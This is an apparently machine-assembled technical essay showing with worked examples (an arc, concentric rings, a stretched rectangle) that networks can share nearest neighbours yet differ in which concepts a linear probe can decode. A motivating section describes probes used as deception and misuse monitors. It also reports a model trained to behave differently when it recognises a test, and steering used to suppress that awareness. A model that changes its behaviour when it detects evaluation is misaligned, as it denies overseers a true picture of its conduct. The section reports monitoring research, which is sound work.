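# Why preserved nearest-neighbour structure does not preserve linear decodability of concepts

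## What do shared neighbours and linear decodability measure?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers at every layer, and researchers compare networks by comparing these lists. If each list is treated as a point in space, nearest-neighbour structure is the pattern of which inputs lie close together. Linear decodability is how well a weighted sum of the numbers indicates whether an input has some property, such as being a true statement. Both depend on how the points are arranged, but two networks can have the same neighbours and still differ in what a weighted sum can detect.

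### Activations as a cloud of points

An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and d is several thousand in current language models. A language model holds a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers have to reduce these to one activation per text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, take the activation at the last token. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, average over all the tokens. Either way, n inputs give a cloud of n points.

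To compare two networks, researchers run the same n inputs through both. This produces two clouds of points with a known pairing, since point 5 in each cloud comes from the same input. (When one network handles images and the other text, the pair is usually an image and its caption.) The coordinates are not comparable, because the seventeenth coordinate in network A has no particular relation to the seventeenth in network B, and the two layers may differ in width. Many similarity scores therefore measure relations within each cloud, such as the distances between its points, and then check whether those relations match across the two clouds.

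### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap is a score of this kind. For an input i, let N_A(i) be the set of the k other inputs whose activations lie nearest to that of i in network A, and let N_B(i) be the same set in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose there are eight inputs and k = 3, and take input 1. Its distances to the other seven might be as follows.

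| Distance from input 1 to input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Network B | 6 | 2 | 15 | 5 | 9 | 30 | 11 |

The three inputs nearest to input 1 are 2, 3 and 4 in network A and 3, 5 and 2 in network B. Inputs 2 and 3 appear in both sets, so input 1 contributes 2/3. The score is the average of these fractions over all eight inputs. A score of 1 means that every input has the same k neighbours in both networks, and 0 means that no input has any of the same neighbours in both.

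Network B's distances are mostly far larger than network A's, but this does not affect the score. Squaring every distance in the second row would not change the score either, because the order would stay the same. The order within the set of three also has no effect, so input 2 counts in full even though it is the nearest neighbour in network A and only the third nearest in network B.

The score is usually called mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, or mutual kNN. "Mutual" refers to the two networks, so input 3 can count as a neighbour of input 1 even if input 1 is not among input 3's own nearest neighbours.

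Two unrelated networks score above 0 on average, because some neighbours coincide by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that the expected score for independent clouds is k/(n−1). Network B's k neighbours are then a random draw from the n−1 other inputs, so each of network A's neighbours has a chance of k/(n−1) of being among them. The expected number of shared neighbours is k · k/(n−1), and dividing by k gives the result. With eight inputs and k = 3, the chance level is 3/7, or about 0.43, so a contribution of 2/3 is only modestly above chance. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 on 1,024 image–caption pairs, where the chance level for one pair of layers is just under 0.01. They reported the highest score over many pairs of layers, and Gröger and colleagues point out that taking the maximum raises the chance level.

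Studies measure "nearest" by Euclidean distance (the ordinary straight-line distance) or by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two activations, which ignores their lengths). The choice makes no difference once every activation has length 1, a step that Huh and colleagues apply first. For two such activations u and v,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so the smallest distance always goes with the largest cosine. On activations of unequal length the two measures can pick different neighbours. The worked examples here use Euclidean distance.

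### Concepts and linear probes

Neighbour overlap can be measured without any information about what the inputs mean. Linear decodability is always measured for a particular concept, which is a yes-or-no property of inputs, given by labels. Sadeghi and Becker use answers to questions, labelled true or false, and restaurant-style reviews from Yelp, labelled positive or negative. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, the concept is whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from real use.

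A linear probe is a classifier that gives each activation h a score and compares the score with a threshold, often 0:

score(h) = w · h + b

Here w holds one weight per coordinate, w · h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Researchers find w and b by training on labelled activations while the network stays frozen. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, trains probes to flag falsehoods by minimising the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y · score)), where y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. The loss is small when the score has the right sign and is far from zero.

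The points whose score equals the threshold form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. A linear probe therefore splits activation space along a flat boundary.

For example, a concept might be present at the two-dimensional activations (3, 1) and (5, 3) and absent at (0, 2) and (2, 0). With w = (1, 1) and b = −3, the scores are 1 and 5 for the inputs with the concept and −1 for both inputs without it, so the line x + y = 3 separates the two groups.

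Linear decodability is how well such a probe does on inputs it was not trained on. With several thousand coordinates and fewer training examples than coordinates, some flat cut will usually fit any labelling of the training inputs, even a random one, so a perfect fit to them is not evidence that the concept is linearly decodable.

A more flexible classifier would often do better than a weighted sum, but researchers use the weighted sum as a rough proxy for what the network can use. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, describe the usual premise that whatever a linear decoder can extract from a layer is readily accessible to the layers immediately downstream. They allow that the proxy may be imperfect. The failure of a linear probe does not show that the information is missing, because a curved boundary may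 still separate the two groups where no flat one can.

The standard measure of a probe's success is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random positive example h⁺ scores above a random negative example h⁻, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(score(h⁺) > score(h⁻)) + ½ P(score(h⁺) = score(h⁻))

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The four activations above form four positive–negative pairs. The probe with w = (1, 1) orders all four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. A probe with w = (0, 1), which uses only the second coordinate, gives the positives scores of 1 and 3 and the negatives scores of 2 and 0. It orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

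AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If b in the first probe were 0 instead of −3, all four scores would be positive and a threshold of 0 would flag every input, but the AUC would still be 1. A high AUC therefore means that w points in a useful direction, but the threshold may still be poor.

### Difference of means and steering vectors

There is a simpler way to get a direction for a concept, with no training at all. The difference of means is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it:

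Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

In the example, μ₁ = (4, 2) and μ₀ = (1, 1), so Δμ = (3, 1). Used as the weights of a probe, this vector also orders all four pairs correctly. Δμ does not depend on how widely the activations spread within each group, but a trained probe's weights can, so the two directions generally differ.

The more common use of Δμ is to change what a model does. A steering vector v is a fixed vector that researchers add to activations while the model runs, leaving its weights alone:

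h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. With v = Δμ and α = 1, the activation (0, 2) moves to (3, 3), and its score under the first probe rises from −1 to 3. Crossing the cut may not change behaviour, since this depends on how the later layers respond. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that the push can also reduce fluency and general capability. For this reason, Sadeghi and Becker compare directions only at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. At those strengths, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the direction that detected a concept best was not the one that steered it best.

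### Why safety work uses these tools, and why it would move them

Probes appeal to safety teams mainly because they cost little to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every conversation could double the running cost, whereas a probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed. The best probes, which are more elaborate than a single weighted sum, performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. However, probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, which is a serious weakness.

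Probes may also detect things that a model's text does not show. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied linear probes as monitors for deception. These probes can do well, but they also respond to spurious correlations and raise false alarms on honest answers. The best single probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing a probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. If that pattern holds, a developer needs several probes for each model and labelled data for each probe.

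Steering can make tests more informative when a model might behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python type hints during evaluation, then used a steering vector to suppress its awareness of being tested. The steered model behaved during evaluation as it would have in deployment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness.

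Hua and colleagues built their vector from the original model, and it still worked after the extra training. This is a mild case of carrying a tool over from one network to another. Labelled examples of deception are laborious to produce, and new models keep arriving. A tool that could be carried over from an old model to a new one, or from a small model to a large one, would save much of that work.

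Between separately trained models a direction cannot simply be copied, because the two activation spaces have different coordinates and often different widths. Researchers first fit a map from one space to the other, usually an affine map, which is a linear map followed by a shift:

g(h) = Mh + c

The matrix M can rotate, stretch or shear the cloud, and c shifts the whole cloud by a fixed amount. An affine map keeps straight lines straight. Sadeghi and Becker fit one by regression on neutral text, without concept labels, so that Mh_A + c is as close as possible to h_B, model B's activation on the same text.

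A steering vector v then becomes Mv in the new model. The shift drops out, because a steering vector is a displacement: g(h + v) − g(h) = Mv. A probe needs a map in the other direction, from model B back to model A. If h_A ≈ M′h_B + c′, then substituting into the old score gives

w · h_A + b ≈ (M′ᵀw) · h_B + (w · c′ + b)

which is again a weighted sum plus a constant, now in the coordinates of model B. Probes carried in this way kept 81–91% of the receiving model's own above-chance AUC (that is, AUC minus 0.5).

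Other work has transferred probes and steering vectors from smaller models to larger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from related 1- and 3-billion-parameter models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports transferring probes between two small Pythia models, and transferring steering vectors between two Gemma models to change the language of a reply. All of these results rely on a fitted linear or affine map, not on a neighbour score.

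### Close points and flat cuts

The distinction between shared neighbours and linear decodability has become pressing since Gröger and colleagues proposed in 2026 that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, but not on shared distances, as they grow more capable. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, place neighbour overlap among the weaker criteria of agreement. Two models can share neighbourhoods without a linear probe for one having a counterpart in the other, although a reader might reasonably expect it to have one.

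Neighbour overlap depends only on which points are close to which, so distant groups of points can move relative to one another without changing the score, as long as each point keeps the same neighbours. A linear probe depends on the arrangement of all the points, because all inputs with the concept, however far apart, have to fall on the same side of one flat surface. Preserving neighbours therefore does not guarantee preserving linear decodability.

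Harvey and colleagues note that shifting or rotating the cloud leaves the accuracy of a linear decoder unchanged, provided the decoder has a constant term and a standard penalty on large weights. More generally, any reversible affine map turns flat cuts into flat cuts, so a concept that a flat cut separated before the map can still be separated by one afterwards. A map that bends space may not preserve this separability, even if it is continuous and sends no two points to the same place. Keeping every neighbour set intact might or might not rule out bending that destroys separability. If it did, a high overlap score on unlabelled text would be good reason to expect that a concept with a flat cut in one model has a flat cut in the other.

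## How can a warp keep every neighbour and change linear separability?

A warp can keep every neighbour set intact and still bend the representation in a way that changes linear separability. For example, when a line segment is bent into a curve, every input can keep exactly the same neighbours, while a concept that no linear probe can detect on the segment becomes perfectly linearly separable on the curve.

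### The arc

Suppose network A's activations have a single coordinate, t, which ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. The concept is present when t is between −0.5 and 0.5 and absent otherwise. The concept could be "comfortable temperature", with cold inputs below that range and hot ones above it.

A linear score on one coordinate t has the form wt + b, so as t increases it always rises, always falls or stays constant. If it rises, every positive example scores above the whole left third and below the whole right third, so a random positive outscores a random negative exactly half the time. If it falls, every positive scores below the left third and above the right third, which gives the same result. If it stays constant, every comparison is a tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.5 for any w and b.

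Network B holds the same inputs along a semicircle. The segment has length 3 and a semicircle of radius R has length πR, so a radius of R = 3/π ≈ 0.955 bends the segment without stretching it. The input at t moves to

(R sin(t/R), R cos(t/R))

The midpoint of the segment goes to the top of the arc, at a height of 0.955, and the two ends go to height 0. The edges of the concept, at t = ±0.5, lie at an angle of 0.5/R = π/6 (30°) from the top, so their height is R cos 30° ≈ 0.827. Height falls steadily from the top towards either end, so the middle third lies above 0.827 and the rest lies below it. A horizontal cut at that height separates the concept perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

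The neighbours have not changed. Two inputs at s and t are |s − t| apart on the segment, and on the arc the straight-line distance between them is

2R sin(|s − t| / 2R)

The largest possible |s − t| is 3, which makes the angle inside the sine π/2. The sine increases for angles from 0 to π/2, so a longer distance on the segment always becomes a longer distance on the arc. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.955, 1.654 and 1.910, so the long distances shrink more than the short ones but the order stays the same.

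Six inputs are enough to check this by hand. The last two columns give distances from the input at t = 0.1.

| t | Concept | Position on the arc | Distance on the segment | Distance on the arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | absent | (−0.934, 0.199) | 1.4 | 1.278 |
| −0.7 | absent | (−0.639, 0.710) | 0.8 | 0.777 |
| −0.4 | present | (−0.388, 0.872) | 0.5 | 0.494 |
| 0.1 | present | (0.100, 0.950) | – | – |
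| 0.8 | absent | (0.710, 0.639) | 0.7 | 0.684 |
| 1.4 | absent | (0.950, 0.100) | 1.3 | 1.202 |

In both networks, the neighbours of the input at 0.1, from nearest to farthest, are the inputs at −0.4, 0.8, −0.7, 1.4 and −1.3. On the segment, a score that increases from left to right places each of the two positives above two of the four negatives, so it orders four of the eight positive–negative pairs correctly. On the arc, the positives have heights of 0.872 and 0.950, while the highest negative has a height of 0.710, so height orders all eight pairs correctly.

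Neighbour overlap is 1 for every k here, so no choice of k would reveal the difference. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* that, when no distances tie, overlap is 1 at every k if and only if both representations give the same ranking of the other inputs by distance from each input. The arc also keeps the order of distances between pairs that share no input, which is a stricter condition.

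The semicircle is the tightest circular bend that keeps the order of all distances. If the segment were bent into three quarters of a circle, its two ends would be 0.90 apart but each would be 1.18 from the midpoint, whereas on the straight segment the ends are farther from each other than from the midpoint. Short neighbour lists would still stay the same.

Networks can learn bends of this kind. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) describes a similar problem, in which one class occupies the middle of a line and the other lies on both sides. A network with a two-unit hidden layer learned to bend the line into a curve so that a straight cut separated the classes.

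### The rings

On the arc, the inputs run right up to the edge of the concept. A second construction leaves a gap between the classes, which makes it easier to see how strong the effect is. Put 100 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 and another 100 on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. The concept is being on the outer ring. Network A holds the rings flat, in two coordinates. Network B adds a height:

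(x, y) → (x, y, c(x² + y²))

Since x² + y² is the squared distance from the centre, every point on the inner ring rises to height c and every point on the outer ring to height 4c, a gap of 3c.

In network A, every linear score has an AUC of exactly 0.5. For every point h, each ring also contains the opposite point −h. Replacing every point with its opposite leaves both rings unchanged but reverses every comparison between a positive and a negative example, so the positive example must score higher as often as it scores lower. In network B, every outer point has a greater height than every inner point for any c above 0, so height alone gives an AUC of 1.

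In network A, the ten nearest neighbours of each point are the five points on either side of it on the same ring. Adjacent points on a ring are 3.6° apart, so the straight-line distance between two points m steps apart on a ring of radius r is 2r sin(1.8° × m). The five nearest points on either side therefore lie within 0.313 on the inner ring and within 0.626 on the outer ring, while any point on the other ring is at least 1 away.

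The lift raises two points on the same ring by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same. It moves points on different rings farther apart, from a distance of d to √(d² + 9c²). Each point therefore keeps the same ten nearest neighbours for every c, whether c is 0.001 or 1,000.

Unlike the arc, the rings keep the same nearest neighbours only for short lists. In the flat version, an outer point's seventeenth-nearest neighbour is the inner point directly inward from it, at a distance of 1. The next points on its own ring are 1.116 away. Once c exceeds about 0.165, the lift makes the inner point farther away than those points, so the lists of 17 nearest neighbours differ.

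A single threshold in network A can beat guessing even though the AUC is 0.5. A vertical cut just to the right of the inner ring has all 100 inner points on one side and 33 of the 100 outer points on the other. It classifies 133 of the 200 points correctly, or about two thirds, compared with half for guessing. The AUC stays at 0.5 because the same score ranks just as many outer points, on the far left, below the entire inner ring. Accuracy at one well-chosen threshold can therefore make a concept look partly decodable when the score ranks positives above negatives no better than chance.

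The flat rings also show that a clear gap between two classes does not guarantee that they are linearly separable. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) relates linear separability to whether the classes form disconnected pieces. The rings are disconnected, with a gap of 1 between them and at most 0.126 between adjacent points on the same ring, but no straight line separates them.

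### How a curve becomes a coordinate

In both examples, one of network B's coordinates is a nonlinear function of network A's coordinates, and the concept is present where that function exceeds a threshold. On the segment, the concept is present where cos(t/R) is large, and network B's height is R cos(t/R). On the rings, it is present where x² + y² is large, and network B's height is c(x² + y²). A linear probe on network A fails because it can only threshold a weighted sum of the coordinates, and cannot square them or take their cosine. On network B, the probe can threshold the height directly.

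Translating network B's flat cuts back into network A shows how much this adds. A plane in network B satisfies

w₁x + w₂y + w₃z + b = 0

and substituting z = c(x² + y²) gives

w₁x + w₂y + w₃c(x² + y²) + b = 0

In network A's plane this is a circle, or a straight line if w₃ = 0, so a linear probe on the lifted rings can use any circle or line in that plane. The horizontal cut halfway between the lifted rings corresponds to the circle x² + y² = 2.5, with radius about 1.58.

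Each warp makes only some concepts linearly separable, depending on the new coordinate it introduces. A straight line crosses the semicircle at most twice, so a linear probe on the arc can pick out only an interval of the segment or everything outside one. If a concept is present in the second and fourth of five equal stretches of the segment, it has four boundaries, and no line in the arc's plane can match them all.

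Under both warps, every concept with a flat cut in network A also has one in network B, because the lifted rings keep their x and y coordinates and the horizontal position on the arc still rises with t. Some concepts lose their flat cut going from B to A. Neighbour overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which network has the more useful arrangement.

A more extreme warp makes every concept separable on a given set of points. The Gaussian kernel is a standard tool in machine learning that implicitly maps points into a space with infinitely many dimensions. As *A Primer on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) explains, a straight line does not stay straight under this map. The squared distance between the images of x and y is

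2 − 2 exp(−½‖x − y‖²)

which always increases with the original distance. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.887, 1.315 and 1.406, so the map keeps every neighbour list at every k, just as the arc does. But *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* includes a proof that, after this map, some flat cut fits any labelling of any finite set of distinct points. This concerns only the given points, not decodability on unseen inputs.

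The warp does not need infinitely many dimensions, because the images of n points span at most n. *Low-Dimensional Embeddings for Gaussian Kernels on Manifolds* (2026) gives finite-dimensional maps that approximately preserve the kernel's nearest neighbours. The number of dimensions these maps need depends on the shape of the data rather than on the dimension of the original space.

Ordinary training objectives can lead to the same relation between distances, at least in an idealised model. Contrastive learning trains a network to place matching inputs close together and other inputs farther apart, and it can use several different loss functions. Shi and colleagues study two learners that see data from the same source but minimise different contrastive losses. As the data grow, the squared distances D_A and D_B between their activations come to satisfy

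D_B = 2(1 − exp(−D_A / 2τ))

where τ is a training setting, the temperature. At τ = 1 this is the Gaussian-kernel formula. The result is not itself a case of lost decodability. The model has finitely many inputs and enough dimensions for some flat cut to fit any labelling of them in either network. But it does show that a change of loss function alone can produce a warp that keeps every neighbour.

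### What the extra dimension frees

Both examples give network B one more dimension than network A. For the complete rings, no continuous one-to-one map of the plane to itself could make them linearly separable. Such a map turns the outer ring into a closed curve and keeps the inner ring inside it. If the curve lies entirely on one side of a straight line, everything inside it does too, including the inner ring, so the line does not separate the two rings. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Relocation of compact sets in ℝⁿ by diffeomorphisms and linear separability*, use this argument for two discs inside a ring, with maps that are smooth in both directions.

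In the plane, every path from the inside of a ring to the outside crosses the ring. A third dimension removes this obstruction because a path can go over the ring instead. The lift uses this freedom by moving the rings to different heights.

The shape of the lift does not matter much. *Explicit neural network classifiers for non-separable data* (2025) separates concentric data with an extra dimension and a cone. Yang and colleagues show that one extra dimension is always enough for a finite number of classes, provided that each class occupies a closed and bounded region and the regions do not overlap. One of their maps adds a coordinate that is 0 on one class and a large constant on the other. If all the near neighbours of each input belong to its own class, as on the rings, this map also keeps the neighbour lists unchanged.

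The obstruction also limits narrow networks. The 2014 essay proves that a network with at most two units per layer cannot perfectly separate a disc from a ring around it, although its example network still reached 80% accuracy. Ren and Lim (2026) tested a three-dimensional version in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, where the classes are two interlocking hoops. They trained networks three units wide, with 30 random starts at each depth. Networks with ReLU, an activation function that never decreases as its input rises, did not exceed 92.8% accuracy at any depth. Some networks with GELU, which dips before it rises, reached 100%.

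The dip matters because it lets a network fold space, which separates the classes without an extra dimension. On the flat rings, replacing (x, y) with (|x|, |y|) folds each ring into a quarter circle. The sum of the two new coordinates lies between 1 and 1.414 on the inner ring and between 2 and 2.828 on the outer ring, so a straight line where the sum equals 1.7 separates them. But folding is not one-to-one and does not preserve neighbours. It places most points exactly on top of three others that were far away, and a typical point keeps at most two of its original ten neighbours.

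The argument about enclosure applies to complete rings, but comparisons of networks always use a finite number of inputs. An outer ring of 100 points has gaps. Yang and colleagues show that the original number of dimensions is enough for linear separation whenever separate balls can cover the data with only one class in each ball. Tiny discs around the 200 points meet this condition, so a continuous one-to-one map of the plane can pull the inner points out through the gaps, although it must severely distort the space between the points.

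Such a map can even keep the lists of ten, for example by sliding the inner ring's 100 points ten units to the right as a group. Distances within each ring stay the same and the rings are now at least 7 apart, so every point keeps its ten neighbours, and the vertical line x = 5 separates the classes. Soares and colleagues give a similar example, in which moving a whole cluster changes the overall layout but leaves neighbour overlap at 1 for a k just below the cluster size. An extra dimension is therefore not strictly necessary for short lists on a finite sample, but it allows a smooth, gentle map to separate the complete rings.

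Agreement at every k is far more restrictive when the map adds no extra dimension. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) considers points that densely fill a connected open region of d-dimensional space, and a map from those points into d-dimensional space. If the map keeps every point's ranking of the others by distance, it must be a similarity, which combines rotation or reflection, uniform scaling and a shift. A similarity keeps flat cuts flat, so perfect neighbour agreement would preserve linear separability in this setting. The theorem does not apply to the arc because the arc moves points from a line into a plane.

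Real activations are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. Filling a ten-dimensional region with even a coarse grid of ten points along each axis would take ten billion inputs, and activations have thousands of coordinates. Studies that scale every activation to length 1 also place all the points on the surface of a sphere, which fills no open region of the surrounding space. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) cautions that uniqueness results of this kind do not immediately extend to a sphere, because they require points that fill such a region.

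### Margin against noise

Without noise, the AUC on the lifted rings jumps from 0.5 to 1 as soon as c is above 0, so it is the same for a tiny lift as for a large one. The margin, which is the distance from the cut to the nearest point, grows with the lift. With a horizontal cut halfway between the rings, the margin is 1.5c, or 0.15 when c = 0.1 and 1.5 when c = 1.

Suppose that network B's height also contains random noise, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and is independent for each point. An outer point then has height 4c + e₁ and an inner point has height c + e₂. The outer point is higher whenever e₂ − e₁ is less than 3c. The difference between two independent noise terms has standard deviation σ√2, so

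AUC = Φ(3c / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Only the ratio of c to σ matters.

| Noise σ | AUC when c = 0.1 | AUC when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.760 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.584 | 0.983 |

When σ = 1, a lift of c = 0.1 makes linear decoding barely better than guessing. An AUC of 0.9 requires c to be about 0.6σ, and an AUC of 0.99 requires about 1.1σ.

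Large noise also disrupts the neighbour lists, because adjacent points on the inner ring are only 0.063 apart. At σ = 1, the random height differences are much larger than this spacing, so the neighbour lists no longer match between the two networks. At σ = 0.03, the lists of ten are almost certain to stay the same. On the inner ring, a point's sixth neighbour on one side could become closer than its fifth only if the noise created a height difference of at least 0.206, which is nearly five standard deviations. At this noise level, a lift of c = 0.1 gives essentially perfect separation, and a lift of c = 0.01 still gives an AUC of 0.76. A small change in the arrangement can therefore make a large difference to a linear probe, as long as the noise in that direction is even smaller.

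Neighbour agreement does limit the margin when an input's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class. If a cut in network B has margin m, two inputs on opposite sides of it are at least 2m apart, so m can be at most half the distance from that input to its nearest neighbour. With 300 inputs spaced 0.01 apart on the segment, the inputs on either side of the concept's edge are still nearest neighbours on the arc, so no cut there can have a margin above about 0.005. On the rings, every point's near neighbours are in its own class, so the margin can grow indefinitely without changing the lists of ten nearest neighbours.

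### A stretch that reorders neighbours

The converse also fails, since two networks can agree on every linearly separable concept and share no nearest neighbours. This can happen when four inputs lie at the corners of a rectangle in network A and network B stretches the horizontal axis by a factor of ten.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Nearest neighbour in A | Nearest neighbour in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
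| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | (10, 2) | 3 | 2 |

In network A, each input's nearest neighbour is the other input in the same row, while in network B it is the other input in the same column. The overlap at k = 1 is therefore 0, below the chance level of 1/3.

The stretch has no effect on linear separability. If the concept is present for inputs 2 and 4, the line x = 0.5 separates it in network A and the line x = 5 separates it in network B. More generally, a probe with weights (w₁, w₂) in network A gives the same scores as a probe with weights (w₁/10, w₂) and the same constant in network B, so each concept has the same best achievable AUC in both networks. If the concept is present only for inputs 1 and 4, which are diagonally opposite, no line separates it in either network.

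The low neighbour score here is not a fault of the measure. Soares and colleagues endorse the common view that a similarity measure should ignore shifts, rotations and uniform scaling, but not every reversible linear map. A measure built on that view will detect some changes, such as this stretch, that do not affect which concepts a flat cut can separate.

Preserving neighbours and preserving linear separability are logically independent, because all four combinations are possible. A rotation preserves both, and folding the rings changes both. The arc preserves neighbours but changes linear separability, while the stretch changes neighbours but preserves linear separability.

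## Why do neighbour and topology scores miss the change?

Neighbour overlap depends only on the order of the distances from each input. Bending the segment into an arc keeps that order, so the overlap stays at 1. Scores based on clusters and loops use distances differently, but they can also stay at or near perfect agreement when a concept becomes linearly decodable.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) state that if a kind of transformation never changes a score, the score cannot distinguish activations that differ only by such a transformation. The broadest kind in their survey is the affine map, which keeps flat cuts flat. Many maps that bend such cuts also leave neighbour overlap unchanged.

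### What neighbour overlap leaves out

Neighbour overlap does not measure how large distances are or how inputs beyond the k nearest are arranged. Distances can therefore grow in one region of the cloud and shrink in another without changing the score, as long as each input's ranking of its neighbours stays the same.

Shi and colleagues describe the loss of overlap by counting inputs that cross a boundary, which can be any cut-off distance in network B. For a given input, X is the number of its k neighbours in network A that lie beyond the cut-off in B, and Y is the number of its non-neighbours in A that lie within it. The number of neighbours that differ between the two networks is always between X and Y.

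In the earlier eight-input example, the neighbours of input 1 in network A were inputs 2, 3 and 4, which are at distances of 6, 2 and 15 in network B. Only input 4 lies beyond a cut-off of 7, so X = 1. Input 5, at a distance of 5, is the only input within the cut-off that was not a neighbour in A, so Y = 1 and exactly one neighbour differs. On the arc, a cut-off just past the k-th neighbour gives X = Y = 0 for every input and every k.

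### Four levels of agreement

Shi and colleagues arrange criteria for agreement by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets it also meets the other. Four of their criteria form a chain from weakest to strongest.

| What has to match | Changes that make no difference | Segment and arc | Flat and lifted rings, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input's set of k nearest neighbours | Any change that moves no input into or out of a set | Match for every k | Match for k = 10 |
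| Each input's full ranking of the others | An increasing change of the distances from each input | Match | Differ |
| The order of all distances between pairs | One increasing change of all distances | Match | Differ |
| The distances themselves | Rotation, reflection and shift | Differ | Differ |

The arc agrees with the segment at every level except the last. The lifted rings stop agreeing with the flat rings at an earlier level. The 26th-nearest neighbour of an outer point is on the inner ring in the flat version, but on the outer ring after a lift of c = 0.1.

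Only the last level guarantees that every flat cut is preserved. A complete table of distances determines the cloud up to rotation, reflection and shift, all of which keep planes flat. But linear decodability cannot be ranked as a level in the chain, because stretching the rectangle tenfold preserved every flat cut and still failed at the weakest level, with an overlap of 0 at k = 1. Scores that compare distances up to a common scale, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), belong between the last two rows.

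The chain holds for exact agreement, but real networks agree only approximately. A pair of networks can then pass a loose test on distances and still fail a strict test on neighbours, for example when an input's tenth and eleventh neighbours are almost equally far away and a tiny error swaps them.

### Clusters and loops as a threshold grows

Topology-based scores are computed from the shape of a point cloud. The largest body of work covered in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) applies such methods to the internal activations of networks. The main tool is persistent homology, which records how clusters and loops form and disappear as a distance threshold grows.

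At a threshold of zero, every point is its own cluster. As the threshold rises, a link joins any two points closer together than the threshold, and clusters merge when a link connects them. A chain of links that returns to its start forms a loop. Three points that are all linked to one another form a filled triangle, and a loop disappears once filled triangles cover it. Each cluster or loop has a bar, which is the interval from the threshold where it appears to the threshold where it disappears.

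On the rings, the main events are as follows.

| Threshold, flat rings | Threshold, lifted rings (c = 0.1) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | 0.063 | The inner points join into one cluster and form a loop |
| 0.126 | 0.126 | The outer points do the same |
| 1.000 | 1.044 | The two clusters merge |
| 1.004 | 1.048 | Triangles fill the gap between the rings, so the two loops count as one |
| 1.753 | 1.753 | Triangles cover the centre, and the remaining loop disappears |

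The lift delays two of these events by about 4%. It neither adds nor removes clusters or long-lasting loops, although it raises the best AUC for "outer ring" from 0.5 to 1. Persistent homology uses only the distances between points. Two rings form two clusters and two loops whether one lies inside the other, above it or beside it, but a flat cut can separate them only in the last two cases.

### Measuring the difference between two clouds

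A set of bars describes one cloud. To compare two clouds with paired points, Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) builds a third distance table using the shorter of the two networks' distances for each pair of inputs. Clusters in this combined table merge at least as early as in either network. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, explain that each bar measures the gap between the thresholds at which a feature forms in one network and in the combined table. RTD adds up the lengths of these bars. Because the result depends on which network comes first, researchers usually average the two directions.

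Computing the bars for loops is slow on large samples. Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, keep only the merging of clusters, which a minimum spanning tree describes completely. This tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the points, and the lengths of its links are exactly the thresholds at which clusters merge. If L(A) is the total length of the tree for network A, then

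RTD-lite(A, B) = L(A) − L(min(A, B))

where min(A, B) is the combined table. The work grows with the square of the number of inputs.

On the flat rings, the tree has 99 links along the inner ring, 99 along the outer ring and one bridge between them:

L(A) = 99 × 0.0628 + 99 × 0.1256 + 1 ≈ 19.658

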